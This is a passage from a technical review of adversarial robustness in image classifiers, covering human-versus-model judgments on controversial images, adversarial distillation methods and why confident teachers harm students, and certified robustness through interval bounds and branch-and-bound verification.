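The search uses no label and does not assume that nearby images share the same true class. People need to judge only the finished images, so it is practical to use their judgments as the standard. In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 such images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present. Golan and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outputs of nine models. Images generated to make two conventional classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, although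 each classifier labeled them as a digit with high confidence. The model whose outputs were closest to the human ratings learns what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell the digits apart.

In the second experiment, with seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people, a model that combines both kinds of learning predicted people's ratings best, followed by two models trained to resist small perturbations. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On the ordinary photographs alone, the best model was a conventional classifier that did worse on the full set, so matching people well on ordinary images did not mean matching them well on controversial ones.

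Researchers still use the method. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applies it to sets of faces chosen so that each model predicts a different pattern of similarities among the faces.

Meaningless images show that a model is overconfident, but they are a poor test of where its boundary between two real classes lies. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided them by searching the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels. They paired four robust ImageNet classifiers with one another and produced 1,008 images that the two classifiers in a pair assigned to different classes, such as lion and container ship. They searched without gradients, generating 22 candidates at a time, scoring them with both classifiers and shifting the next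 candidates towards the best.

Sixty people then chose between the two classes for these images. On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices, while the majority choice of other participants matched about 86%. The classifiers had to average about 50%, because exactly one of the two can match each choice. But a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have done clearly better than the rest, and none did.

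Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer estimate of the overall mismatch. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Participants had to pick one of the two classes even if an image looked like neither, which could have lowered their agreement with the classifiers, but it would also have lowered their agreement with one another. All of these classifiers have substantial robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, so a model can resist small changes to ordinary photographs and still disagree with people on images further from those photographs.

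## Training a student against each kind of input

The searches that find a student's failures can also supply its training data. In adversarial distillation, a program alters each training image to make the current student do as badly as possible, then adjusts the student's weights so that it does better on the altered image. The program usually repeats this for 200 or 300 passes through the data (epochs), and the alterations change as the student improves. Each method specifies what the search maximises and what answer the student is trained to give. Those two choices determine whether the student learns to classify images correctly, to agree with its teacher, or a mixture of the two.

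### The objectives side by side

In the table, $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label, $p$ the teacher's confidences and $q$ the student's. $H$ is the cross-entropy and $D$ the KL divergence. Training minimises a weighted sum of the last two columns.

| Method | The search maximises | Loss on the altered image | Loss on the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | $H(y, q(x'))$ | $H(y, q(x'))$ | none |
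| ARD (2020) | $H(y, q(x'))$ | $D(p(x) \Vert q(x'))$ | $H(y, q(x))$ |
| RSLAD (2021) | $D(p(x) \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x) \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x) \Vert q(x))$ |
| AdaAD (2023) | $D(p(x') \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x') \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x) \Vert q(x))$, often with no weight |
| AdvFunMatch (2023) | $D(p(x') \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x') \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x) \Vert q(x))$ |
| Faithful distillation (2023) | $D(p(x') \Vert q(x'))$ | $D(p(x') \Vert q(x'))$ | $H(y, q(x))$ |

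Goldblum and colleagues introduced ARD, Zi and colleagues RSLAD, and Huang and colleagues AdaAD. Their losses appear here as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMARD*, and Lee and Chung, in their 2025 paper on sample weighting, list them. (Papers differ in the order of the two arguments of $D$. The table always puts the teacher first.)

ARD adds an attack to Hinton and colleagues' distillation method. It searches for an image that the student misclassifies, then trains the student to give that image the confidences the teacher gave the original. RSLAD replaces the label with the teacher's confidences in both the search and the training. The three methods from 2023 all search for the image on which student and teacher differ most, and train the student to match the teacher there. These methods vary only in how they treat the original image. AdvFunMatch uses no labels and gives the original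 image a tenth of the weight, while faithful distillation keeps the label.

IAD and IGDM also appear in many comparisons. IAD multiplies the distillation loss by $p_y(x')^\beta$, a power of the teacher's confidence in the correct class on the altered image, so the student relies less on the teacher when that confidence is low. The remaining weight goes to the student's own answer on the original image. IGDM is used alongside other methods and compares how each model's output changes between two opposite alterations of an image, so the student learns the direction in which the teacher's answer changes as well as the answer itself.

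### Targets from the original or the altered image

Suppose a teacher has confidence 0.95 in "3" on an original image and 0.70 on an altered version, and the remaining confidence is in "8". ARD and RSLAD train the student to output 0.95 on the altered version, while the three methods from 2023 train it to output 0.70. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would incur a penalty of $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.30) \approx 0.20$ under ARD and RSLAD, and no penalty under the other three methods.

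If the teacher instead switches to "8" on the altered image, ARD and RSLAD still train the student to answer "3", which is correct, while the other three methods train it to answer "8". Agreeing with the teacher on that image therefore lowers the student's robust accuracy. Taking the target from the original image assumes, as the corrupted-instance definition does, that the answer should stay the same throughout the ball, while taking it from the altered image fits the disagreement definition.

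The difference nearly disappears when the teacher's confidences barely change within the ball. If the teacher in the example drops only from 0.95 to 0.94, the penalty for a perfect copy falls to about 0.001. Lamb and colleagues therefore expect faithful distillation and RSLAD to give similar students as the teacher becomes more robust. Their agreement scores are consistent with this. The two students scored almost the same on MNIST, where the teacher was highly robust, and further apart on CIFAR-10, where it was much less robust.

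A teacher can also be so confident that its output is almost the same as the label. Then $p(x)$, $p(x')$ and $y are nearly equal, and on altered images every row of the table reduces to adversarial training without a teacher. The teacher may be an excellent classifier, but its confidences give the student almost no information beyond the labels.

Matching on the altered image has usually raised robust accuracy as well as agreement. Lee and Chung distilled 15 robust CIFAR-10 teachers into a ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and tested the students at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that most papers now use for comparison. Averaged over the teachers, robust accuracy was 45.2% with ARD, 47.6% with RSLAD, 49.1% with AdaAD and 49.6% with AdaAD plus IGDM. AdaAD beat ARD and RSLAD for every teacher. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that needs no teacher,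 reached 46.5%, so students trained with ARD were on average less robust than one trained with TRADES. The ranking depends on the student. *CARD* reports that RSLAD beat AdaAD with both teachers when the student was MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones.

Most of the gain seems to come from changing the search for altered images rather than the training target. Wu and colleagues compared several searches, training every student to match the teacher on the altered image. Searching for the widest gap between student and teacher gave a robust accuracy 3.5 points higher than searching against the label. Searching against the teacher's output on the original image, as RSLAD does, gained only 0.6 points.

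### AdvFunMatch and the results since

In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported a ResNet-18 student that classified 89.08% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 58.30% under AutoAttack. This was the highest robust accuracy for that architecture on RobustBench, the standard public ranking. Their teacher was WRN-28-10, a network with about three times as many weights, which scored 92.44% and 67.31% on the same two measures. The teacher had trained for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images, so the student benefited indirectly from far more data than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

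The objective accounts for only part of the result, as the steps leading up to it show:

| Training of the ResNet-18, same teacher | Unaltered images (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 83.37 | 49.18 |
| RSLAD | 84.91 | 49.03 |
| AdvFunMatch, 300 epochs | 86.58 | 52.40 |
| The same with strong augmentation | 88.83 | 56.71 |
| The same with 1,000 epochs | 89.08 | 58.30 |

AdvFunMatch scored about three points higher than ARD and RSLAD, and nearly one of those points came from randomly enlarging the perturbation ball during training. Strong augmentation (distorting the training images and pasting pieces of one into another) added more than four points, though it had done little for ordinary adversarial training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the labels were the obstacle, because a picture that is part cat and part truck has no good single label, but a teacher can assign it sensible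 confidences. ARD and RSLAD also improved with strong augmentation, but by less.

More recent papers mostly use only random cropping and flipping, so their results are fairly compared with AdvFunMatch's 52.40%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung got 53.45% from AdaAD plus IGDM, using a teacher that scored 56.94%. With a teacher that scored 54.33%, *CARD* reached 53.10% in October 2026. In the same month, *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 52.46% for its method, CGARD, using a teacher with the same design and scores. Under roughly similar conditions, new objectives have added about one point in three years.

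These students are already almost as robust as their teachers. On CIFAR-100, the best *CARD* student has a robust accuracy of 29.00%, compared with 29.19% for its teacher. Much larger gains would require more robust teachers, some of which exceed 70% on CIFAR-10, but distillation from those teachers often fails.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

The most robust of the 15 teachers that Lee and Chung tested scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, but its ResNet-18 students averaged only 43.17% across six distillation methods, three points below TRADES without a teacher. The best students, averaging 51.87%, came from one of the least robust teachers, which scored 56.94%. Larger teachers did not always produce worse students. One with 267 million weights produced students averaging 50.20%, while one with 36 million produced students averaging 42.05%. These two results don't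 fit the usual explanation for why students stop improving, and then get worse, as their teachers grow, a pattern Zi and colleagues noticed in 2021. That explanation was that a small network cannot imitate a much larger one.

The students of the harmful teachers overfit. Their robust accuracy peaks on test images about halfway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) attributes this to training images that are too hard for the student to learn robustly, with the harm depending on how the teacher answers on those images.

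To find the images, they trained 60 networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each of six setups: ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They attacked the best checkpoint of each network, from before it overfit, on all 50,000 training images. They call an image robustly unlearnable for that architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and learnable if all 60 still classified it correctly.

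| Architecture | All 60 wrong (unlearnable) | All 60 right (learnable) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

For the smallest network, 18% of the training images are unlearnable, compared with about 3% for the largest. The paper's CIFAR-100 results repeat the WRN-34-10 figures, so one of the two entries may be a copying error, but the WRN-28-10 row supports the same trend. The count uses training images, so part of this trend may arise because larger networks memorise more of them before their peak. Whether an image is unlearnable also depends on the radius. For a ResNet-18, 38 images are unlearnable at 2/255, 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

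Two experiments link the unlearnable images to overfitting. In the first, Lee and Chung shuffled these images' labels and trained a ResNet-18 by ordinary adversarial training. The model learned to give nearly all of them their shuffled labels under attack, and its test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. In the second, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. Overfitting got worse under ordinary adversarial training and with a harmful teacher, but hardly changed with a helpful one.

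### How a teacher's confidence makes a student memorise noise

Lee and Chung also proved that this can happen in a simplified model with two classes. Each input consists of several patches, one of which carries the signal while the others contain random noise. In most training inputs the signal is a feature $u$ that the student can represent, and in a few it is a feature $v$ that the student cannot. The student is a two-layer network whose weights never have a component along $v$ during training. Both teachers are robust and confident on inputs with $u$. On inputs with $v$, the "bad" teacher uses $v$ and is confident, while the "good" teacher does not use it and gives each class a confidence of 0.5.

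The training loss is ARD's without the label term. If $z$ is the student's score for the correct class, the gradient of this loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = q_y(x') - p_y(x)$$

which is the student's confidence in the correct class minus the teacher's. On an input with $v$, the student starts at about 0.5 because it detects nothing useful. With the good teacher the gradient is close to $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the student has no reason to change. With the bad teacher it is close to $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so every step pushes the student towards more confidence. The student cannot use $v$, so it can become more confident only by memorising the noise in that particular input.

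In the proof, the student learns $u$ early with either teacher, and the inputs with $u$ then hardly affect its weights. With the bad teacher, the inputs with $v$ keep producing gradients until the student has memorised the noise of at least one of them. An attacker can then add that noise to a new input and outweigh the signal from $u$, even though the student learned $u$ correctly. The student's error under attack on new inputs with $u$ is then close to one half or higher, and a handful of inputs with $v$ is enough to cause this. With the good teacher, the error approaches zero and stays near it for longer than the bad teacher's student takes to memorise the noise. The bad teacher's gradients differ from those of ordinary adversarial training by only an exponentially small amount, so its confidences protect the student no better than plain labels would.

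The proof assumes part of its conclusion. The student cannot detect $v$ at all, whereas a real network might learn part of a difficult feature. The attacker can alter only the signal patch during training but everything at test time, so training never includes the attack that defeats the student. Lee and Chung regard the restricted training attack as an idealisation that shows the teacher's supervision alone is enough to cause the failure. The CIFAR-10 experiments are more relevant to practice because their training attack could change any pixel.

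Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Exponential Separation Between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*, compared a learner that receives random labelled examples with one whose teacher answers each attempt with a counterexample, an input on which the attempt is wrong. The second learner can reach the same error with exponentially fewer examples. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class is positive above some unknown threshold. A learner needs about 1,000 random examples to bring its expected error down to one in a thousand. If it receives a random point from the range where it is wrong and moves its boundary there, its error halves on average each time, so ten counterexamples are enough. Each counterexample helps because the learner can represent the correct rule. The blind student learns only about one image from a counterexample that depends on a feature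 it cannot represent.

### Closer imitation and lower robust accuracy

Lee and Chung compared two teachers under five distillation methods, including ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when the teacher is certain and about 2.3 when it divides its confidence evenly among ten classes. On attacked unlearnable images, one teacher had an entropy of 0.059 and the other 1.882. The table gives averages over the five methods for ResNet-18 students at the end of training. All values except the entropy are percentages.

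| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's robust accuracy | 66.10 | 57.71 |
| Students' accuracy on unaltered images | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Students' robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Fall from the peak, in percentage points | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The choice of teacher changed the result by ten points, while the best and worst methods with the same teacher differed by at most 5.5 points. Even the worst method with the uncertain teacher (48.66%) beat the best method with the confident one (43.91%). Stopping training at the peak would have recovered much of the loss, but not all of it.

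The students of the confident teacher imitated it well on the images they trained on. Their robust accuracy was about 53 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 28 points for the other students. On new images the imitation broke down. The robust accuracies of a student and its teacher can differ by at most one minus their distillation agreement, so a gap of about 25 points limits agreement to roughly 75%. The uncertain teacher's smaller gap allows up to 93%. (These limits take the AutoAttack scores at face value.)

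A student that copied a robust teacher perfectly would be equally robust, but a small student cannot do this. When training forces it to match a confident teacher on images that are too hard for it, the student memorises what it cannot otherwise match. A closer match on the training images can therefore lower both the student's robust accuracy and its agreement with the teacher on new images.

Several results support the teacher's confidence as the cause. With four teachers, students' robust accuracy at 8/255 fell in the same order as the teachers' entropy on the unlearnable images, from 55.47% for the most uncertain teacher to 41.85% for the most confident. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, the four students were within two points of one another. Across 19 teachers, entropy on the unlearnable images had a correlation above 0.9 with the students' robust accuracy, while the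 teachers' own robust accuracy did not help identify good teachers. In their earlier paper, Lee and Chung made a helpful teacher more confident by mixing the true label into its outputs. As the label's share rose, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more under attack.

AdvFunMatch is a partial exception. Its teacher was more robust than the confident teacher in the table, yet the student reached 52.40% with ordinary augmentation and showed no overfitting over 1,000 epochs with strong augmentation. The teacher's entropy on unlearnable images is unknown, so it may have been a helpful teacher. Strong augmentation could also have helped, since a student that is rarely trained on the same picture twice has less opportunity to memorise its noise.

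### Changing the weights, the teacher or its inputs

If the harm comes from images on which the teacher is too confident, the simplest remedy is to give those images less weight. Lee and Chung proposed this in 2025, before they had the theory. Their method, SAAD, multiplies each image's loss by the teacher's entropy on the altered image:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i, \qquad w_i = -\sum_c p_c(x'_i) \ln p_c(x'_i)$$

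Here $L_i$ is the loss of AdaAD plus IGDM on image $i$. Suppose a teacher assigns two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on one image, and 0.6 and 0.4 on another. The weights are 0.056 and 0.673, so the second image counts twelve times as much.

With the teacher at 73.71%, weighting raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 44.94% to 50.34%, and with another harmful teacher from 44.76% to 50.35%. With a helpful teacher it made almost no difference (52.55% to 52.69%). SAAD also averages the student's weights over the second half of training, which is known to reduce overfitting, so the weighting may not account for all of the gain. The weighting doesn't distinguish images that are too hard for the student from easy ones on which the teacher is rightly confident, and gives little weight to both. A variant called SAAD-C instead trains the student to match the teacher on the unaltered versions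 of these images. With the 73.71% teacher, that raised accuracy on unaltered images from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Discarding images altogether works less well. A student trained only on the 4,839 images whose alterations carried over to the teacher was slightly less robust than one trained on all 50,000.

*CARD* distils a student in the usual way, then freezes the student and trains the teacher for 20 epochs to agree with it. Given an altered image, the teacher learns to match the student's output on the original. Given the original, the teacher learns to match the student's output on a version altered to help the student get the right answer. The student then trains for another 30 epochs with the revised teacher.

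The teacher may pick up the student's mistakes. *CARD* includes a proof that the teacher chooses the correct class if the student's confidence in that class exceeds its confidence in every other class by at least $m$, and the divergence $D(q \Vert p)$ from the student's output to the teacher's is below $m^2/2$ after training. For a student with confidences of 0.8 and 0.2, $m$ is 0.6, so a divergence below 0.18 is enough. The proof does not cover inputs that the student misclassifies.

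The gains from *CARD* are small. Adding it to AdaAD plus IGDM raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.17 points with one teacher and 0.45 with another, and by 0.83 points on CIFAR-100. For MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, the gains were 0.49 and 0.03 points, and the larger gain came with a 1.68-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images. Differences of a few tenths of a point can easily come from random initialization.

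CGARD leaves the teacher alone and changes its inputs. For each training image, Li and colleagues search for two altered images in the same ball, $x'_S$ for the student and $x'_T$ for the teacher, that make the two models' outputs as different as possible. They require the teacher to be at least as confident in the correct class on $x'_T$ as on the original. The loss combines two targets for the student's output on its own altered image:

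$$L = 0.3\, D\big(p(x'_T) \Vert q(x'_S)\big) + 0.7\, D\big(p(x'_S) \Vert q(x'_S)\big)$$

The first term is close to RSLAD's loss, except that the target comes from a nearby image chosen to suit the teacher. The second term is AdaAD's loss. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with either term alone reached a robust accuracy of about 51.8%, and one trained with both reached 52.46%. AdaAD reached 52.02% in the same experiments and was 1.3 points more accurate on unaltered images.

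CGARD searches for images on which the teacher is more confident, the opposite of what SAAD rewards. The results are compatible because the teachers in both October papers had robust accuracies below 55% on CIFAR-10 and already produced good students with older methods. A more informative test would use CGARD with one of the harmful teachers. If Lee and Chung are right, CGARD should make that teacher's student overfit even more.

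### Choosing an objective and spotting failure

For a student that has to classify inputs correctly, the choice of teacher comes before the choice of loss. Lee and Chung describe a test for choosing a teacher that requires training only one network, not 60. The test involves training a network of the student's size by ordinary adversarial training, collecting the training images that it misclassifies under attack at its peak, and measuring each candidate teacher's entropy on the attacked images. The teacher with the highest entropy is probably the best choice, provided that it is also more robust than the student could become on its own, because a teacher that is uncertain because it is poor would pass the entropy test too. With a good teacher, AdaAD plus IGDM is a sensible default, and strong augmentation is likely to add more than a newer loss. If only a confident teacher is available,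 weighting by entropy is the remedy with the best evidence.

A student that has to behave like its teacher should be trained to match the teacher's output on the altered image, even where the teacher is wrong. AdaAD, AdvFunMatch and faithful distillation all do this. Adding a loss term for the true label works against this aim because it pulls the student away from the teacher's mistakes. IAD also works against it, because it relies less on the teacher's output where the teacher is wrong. Weighting by entropy is risky too, because it gives the least weight to the images on which the teacher is most certain, and disagreements on those may matter most to the user.

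Access to the teacher and computing time can decide which method to use. ARD and RSLAD need only the teacher's confidences on original images, so they work through an online interface that returns confidences, unlike methods that follow the teacher's gradients. Lee and Chung made the search for the widest gap between student and teacher nearly four times as fast, with similar results, by computing the teacher's gradient once per image and using it to make a linear approximation of the teacher's output.

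Accuracy on unaltered images gives almost no warning of failure. It differed by less than a point in the comparison of the confident and uncertain teachers. The clearest sign is robust accuracy that climbs towards 100% on the training images while it falls on held-out ones, so both need checking throughout training, and the student should be saved when its held-out robust accuracy peaks. A student of the same size trained with TRADES and no teacher is a useful baseline. If the distilled student scores lower than this baseline under the same attack, the teacher is making it less robust. If the student is meant to imitate its teacher, their agreement should also be checked on altered images that neither search nor training has used, because the distillation loss can fall when the student is only memorising.

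## Proving that one network resists perturbation

When an attack finds no adversarial example, a better attack might still find one. A certificate rules this out for a given input. In the standard formulation, which Le and Cao (2026) use in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, a network $f$ is locally robust at $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

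A certificate of local robustness is a proof of this statement. It guarantees that the network assigns the same class throughout the ball, but that class may be wrong. The condition also does not depend on the true class of $x'$. If the true class changes inside the ball, as in the invariance adversarial examples described earlier, a certified network must be wrong somewhere in the ball, because its prediction cannot change. Finally, the condition involves only one network, so a teacher and a student can both have certificates for the same image while one classifies it as "3" and the other as "8".

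Informal descriptions of robustness are often stronger than the formal definitions. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces local robustness as predicting every perturbed input correctly, but its formal definition requires only that the network give the same answer as on the original input.

### Adding the correct answer

To exclude certificates for wrong answers, researchers check the original image against its label. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) count an image only if the network classifies the original correctly and a verifier, a program that looks for a proof, then certifies the ball. The share of test images that pass is the certified accuracy:

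$$C(f) = \Pr_x\left[\, f(x) = c(x) \ \text{ and a verifier proves } f(x') = f(x) \text{ for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)\,\right]$$

For every image that passes, $f(x') = c(x)$ throughout the ball, so certified accuracy matches the corrupted-instance definition. Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. One of Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks has a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and an accuracy of 68.39% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy lies between the two.

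The original input's label does not help if the true class changes inside the ball of allowed perturbations. Melis and colleagues certified 94% of MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3, but people assigned a different class to more than a fifth of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that radius.

### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

The simplest way to find a proof is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each input can take in the ball and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. Take a network with inputs $a$ and $b$ and the score

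$$s = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 1$$

ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The network outputs "positive" when its score $s$ is above zero. The original input (1, 0) has a score of 1.

For a layer that computes weighted sums, the method tracks the midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range. If $W$ holds the layer's weights and $v$ its constants, then

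$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + v, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r$$

With a radius of 0.2, $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2. The range of $a-b$ has midpoint 1 and half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it runs from 0.6 to 1.4. The range of $a+b$ is the same. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which proves that the network classifies every input in the ball as "positive".

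The true minimum is higher. If both sums are positive, $b$ cancels out and the score is $2a - 1$, which is 0.6 when $a$ is 0.8. The interval bound is too low because it sets both $a-b$ and $a+b$ to 0.6, which would require $b$ to be 0.2 and −0.2 at the same time.

With a radius of 0.3, the error is large enough that the proof fails. Both sums range from 0.4 to 1.6, so the bound is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.4. In general, the bound is $1 - 4\varepsilon$ and the true minimum is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ for radii up to 0.5. The network is robust at every radius below 0.5, but interval bounds can prove this only for radii below 0.25.

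A method is sound if it never certifies a network that isn't robust. Interval bounds are sound because the calculated range of outputs always contains the true range. They are incomplete because they can fail to certify a robust network, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. A complete method always gives the right answer if it runs long enough.

### Branch and bound

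Treating positive and negative values of $b$ separately can make the proof work at 0.3. When $b$ is between 0 and 0.3, $a-b$ is at least 0.4 and $a+b$ is at least 0.7, so the score is at least 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for negative values, and the two cases together cover the ball.

Verifiers automate this under the name branch and bound:

1. Calculate a bound for the current part of the problem. If the bound proves the property, that part is finished.
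2. If it does not, run the network on the input that the bound suggests as a counterexample. If the network really does change its answer, the verifier has found an adversarial example and stops.
3. Otherwise the alarm was false. Split the part in two and return to step 1 for each half.

Splitting the range of each pixel works poorly for images because they have too many pixels, so verifiers usually split on a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Suppose that input lies between −1 and 3. A common approximation bounds the ReLU's output from above with a straight line that rises from 0 when the input is −1 to 3 when the input is 3. When the input is 0, the line allows an output as high as 0.75, but the true output is 0. If the verifier handles negative and positive inputs as separate cases, the ReLU is exactly linear in each, which removes this error.

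The strongest verifiers combine splitting with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example, $b$ would cancel out of the linear bounds, which would give the true minimum of 0.4 without splitting.

### How hard the proofs are

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with $n$ undecided ReLUs may have $2^n$ of them. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this growth is hard to avoid because deciding whether any input in a region leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly. Specifying which ReLUs are active makes the network a linear function, and a standard method can then quickly find a suitable input or show that there is none. The hard part is finding the right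 combination of active ReLUs. The proof of hardness turns any formula of 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, into a network that produces a chosen output only if the formula has a solution.

Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with quantised weights and a fixed number of bits, so compressing a model this way does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

Typical cases are easier than the worst case but can still take a long time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report tests of six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, has won the competition every year since 2021. With 1,000 seconds per task, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. These timeouts can affect which network looks better. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up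 to 2/255, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of tasks undecided, and a wider version had 60.28% with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would have the higher robust accuracy, 74.6% compared with 72.6%.

The reliability of a certificate also depends on the software that produces it. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported verdict for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an unfinished first-time entry. To catch such errors, one set of test problems converts 100 random 3-SAT formulas, whose answers the organisers know, into networks. Rounding is harder to deal with. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a network may behave differently from its mathematical description when two scores are nearly equal.

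### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

To test how much certified robustness depends on chance, Le and Cao trained ten small networks for each of two tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks were MNIST and recognising frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They trained on images without adversarial alterations and stopped once a network reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images per network.

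| Task and radius | Mean share certified (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The MNIST networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, about 500 times smaller than the spread in certified robustness at a radius of 0.007. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because stopping every network at the same accuracy keeps the accuracies close together. The chosen radii also lie where the certified share falls steeply, so a small difference in how much change a network can withstand produces a large difference in its score. Still, a buyer who sees only the test accuracy of one of these networks cannot tell how robust it is.

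Picking the best seed does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao correlated each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but 0.311 on the Mars pictures at one radius, though the lower figure is very uncertain because there were only ten networks. The Mars scores also count a certificate for a wrong answer as much as one for a right answer, because Le and Cao used the condition without labels. This weakens the scores, since the networks misclassify about 16% of the Mars pictures.

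Le and Cao also list 11 papers that reported improving certified robustness by 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals. They argue that such gains are unconvincing because the largest standard deviations in their own results are 28.9 and 11.8 points. But unlike most of those papers, Le and Cao did not train networks specifically for robustness.

### Distilling a network that can be certified

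Ordinary MNIST networks lose most of their certificates by a radius of 0.008. To get certificates at 0.3, researchers include the bounds in training. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, from June 2026, combines this with adversarial distillation:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{interval}}$$

The first term is ARD's loss without the label term, with an adversarially trained teacher. The second term, which doesn't involve the teacher, uses interval bounds to calculate the worst possible gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others, and penalises the student if the gap is small or negative. The teacher and student are both seven-layer convolutional networks with the same architecture, so the method makes a network easier to certify but not smaller.

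All figures in the table are percentages, and "attack" means AutoAttack.

| Data set and radius | Teacher, unaltered / attack | Student, unaltered / attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.25 / 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.85 / 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 / 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 / 36.69 | 35.84 |
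| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 40.06 / 31.14 | 28.19 |

(TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.)

Melis and colleagues give the teachers' certified accuracy as about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish this. If the verifier could certify 25% of all images, a sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in eighteen. The result does show that a verifier may prove far less robustness than attacks suggest. The CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 withstands AutoAttack on more images than its student does, and may well be more robust, but the verifier produced proofs only for the student. Making the student provable lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 9.5 points, and the loss at 8/255 is almost 20 points. Certifying the student at 2/255 took about three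 days.

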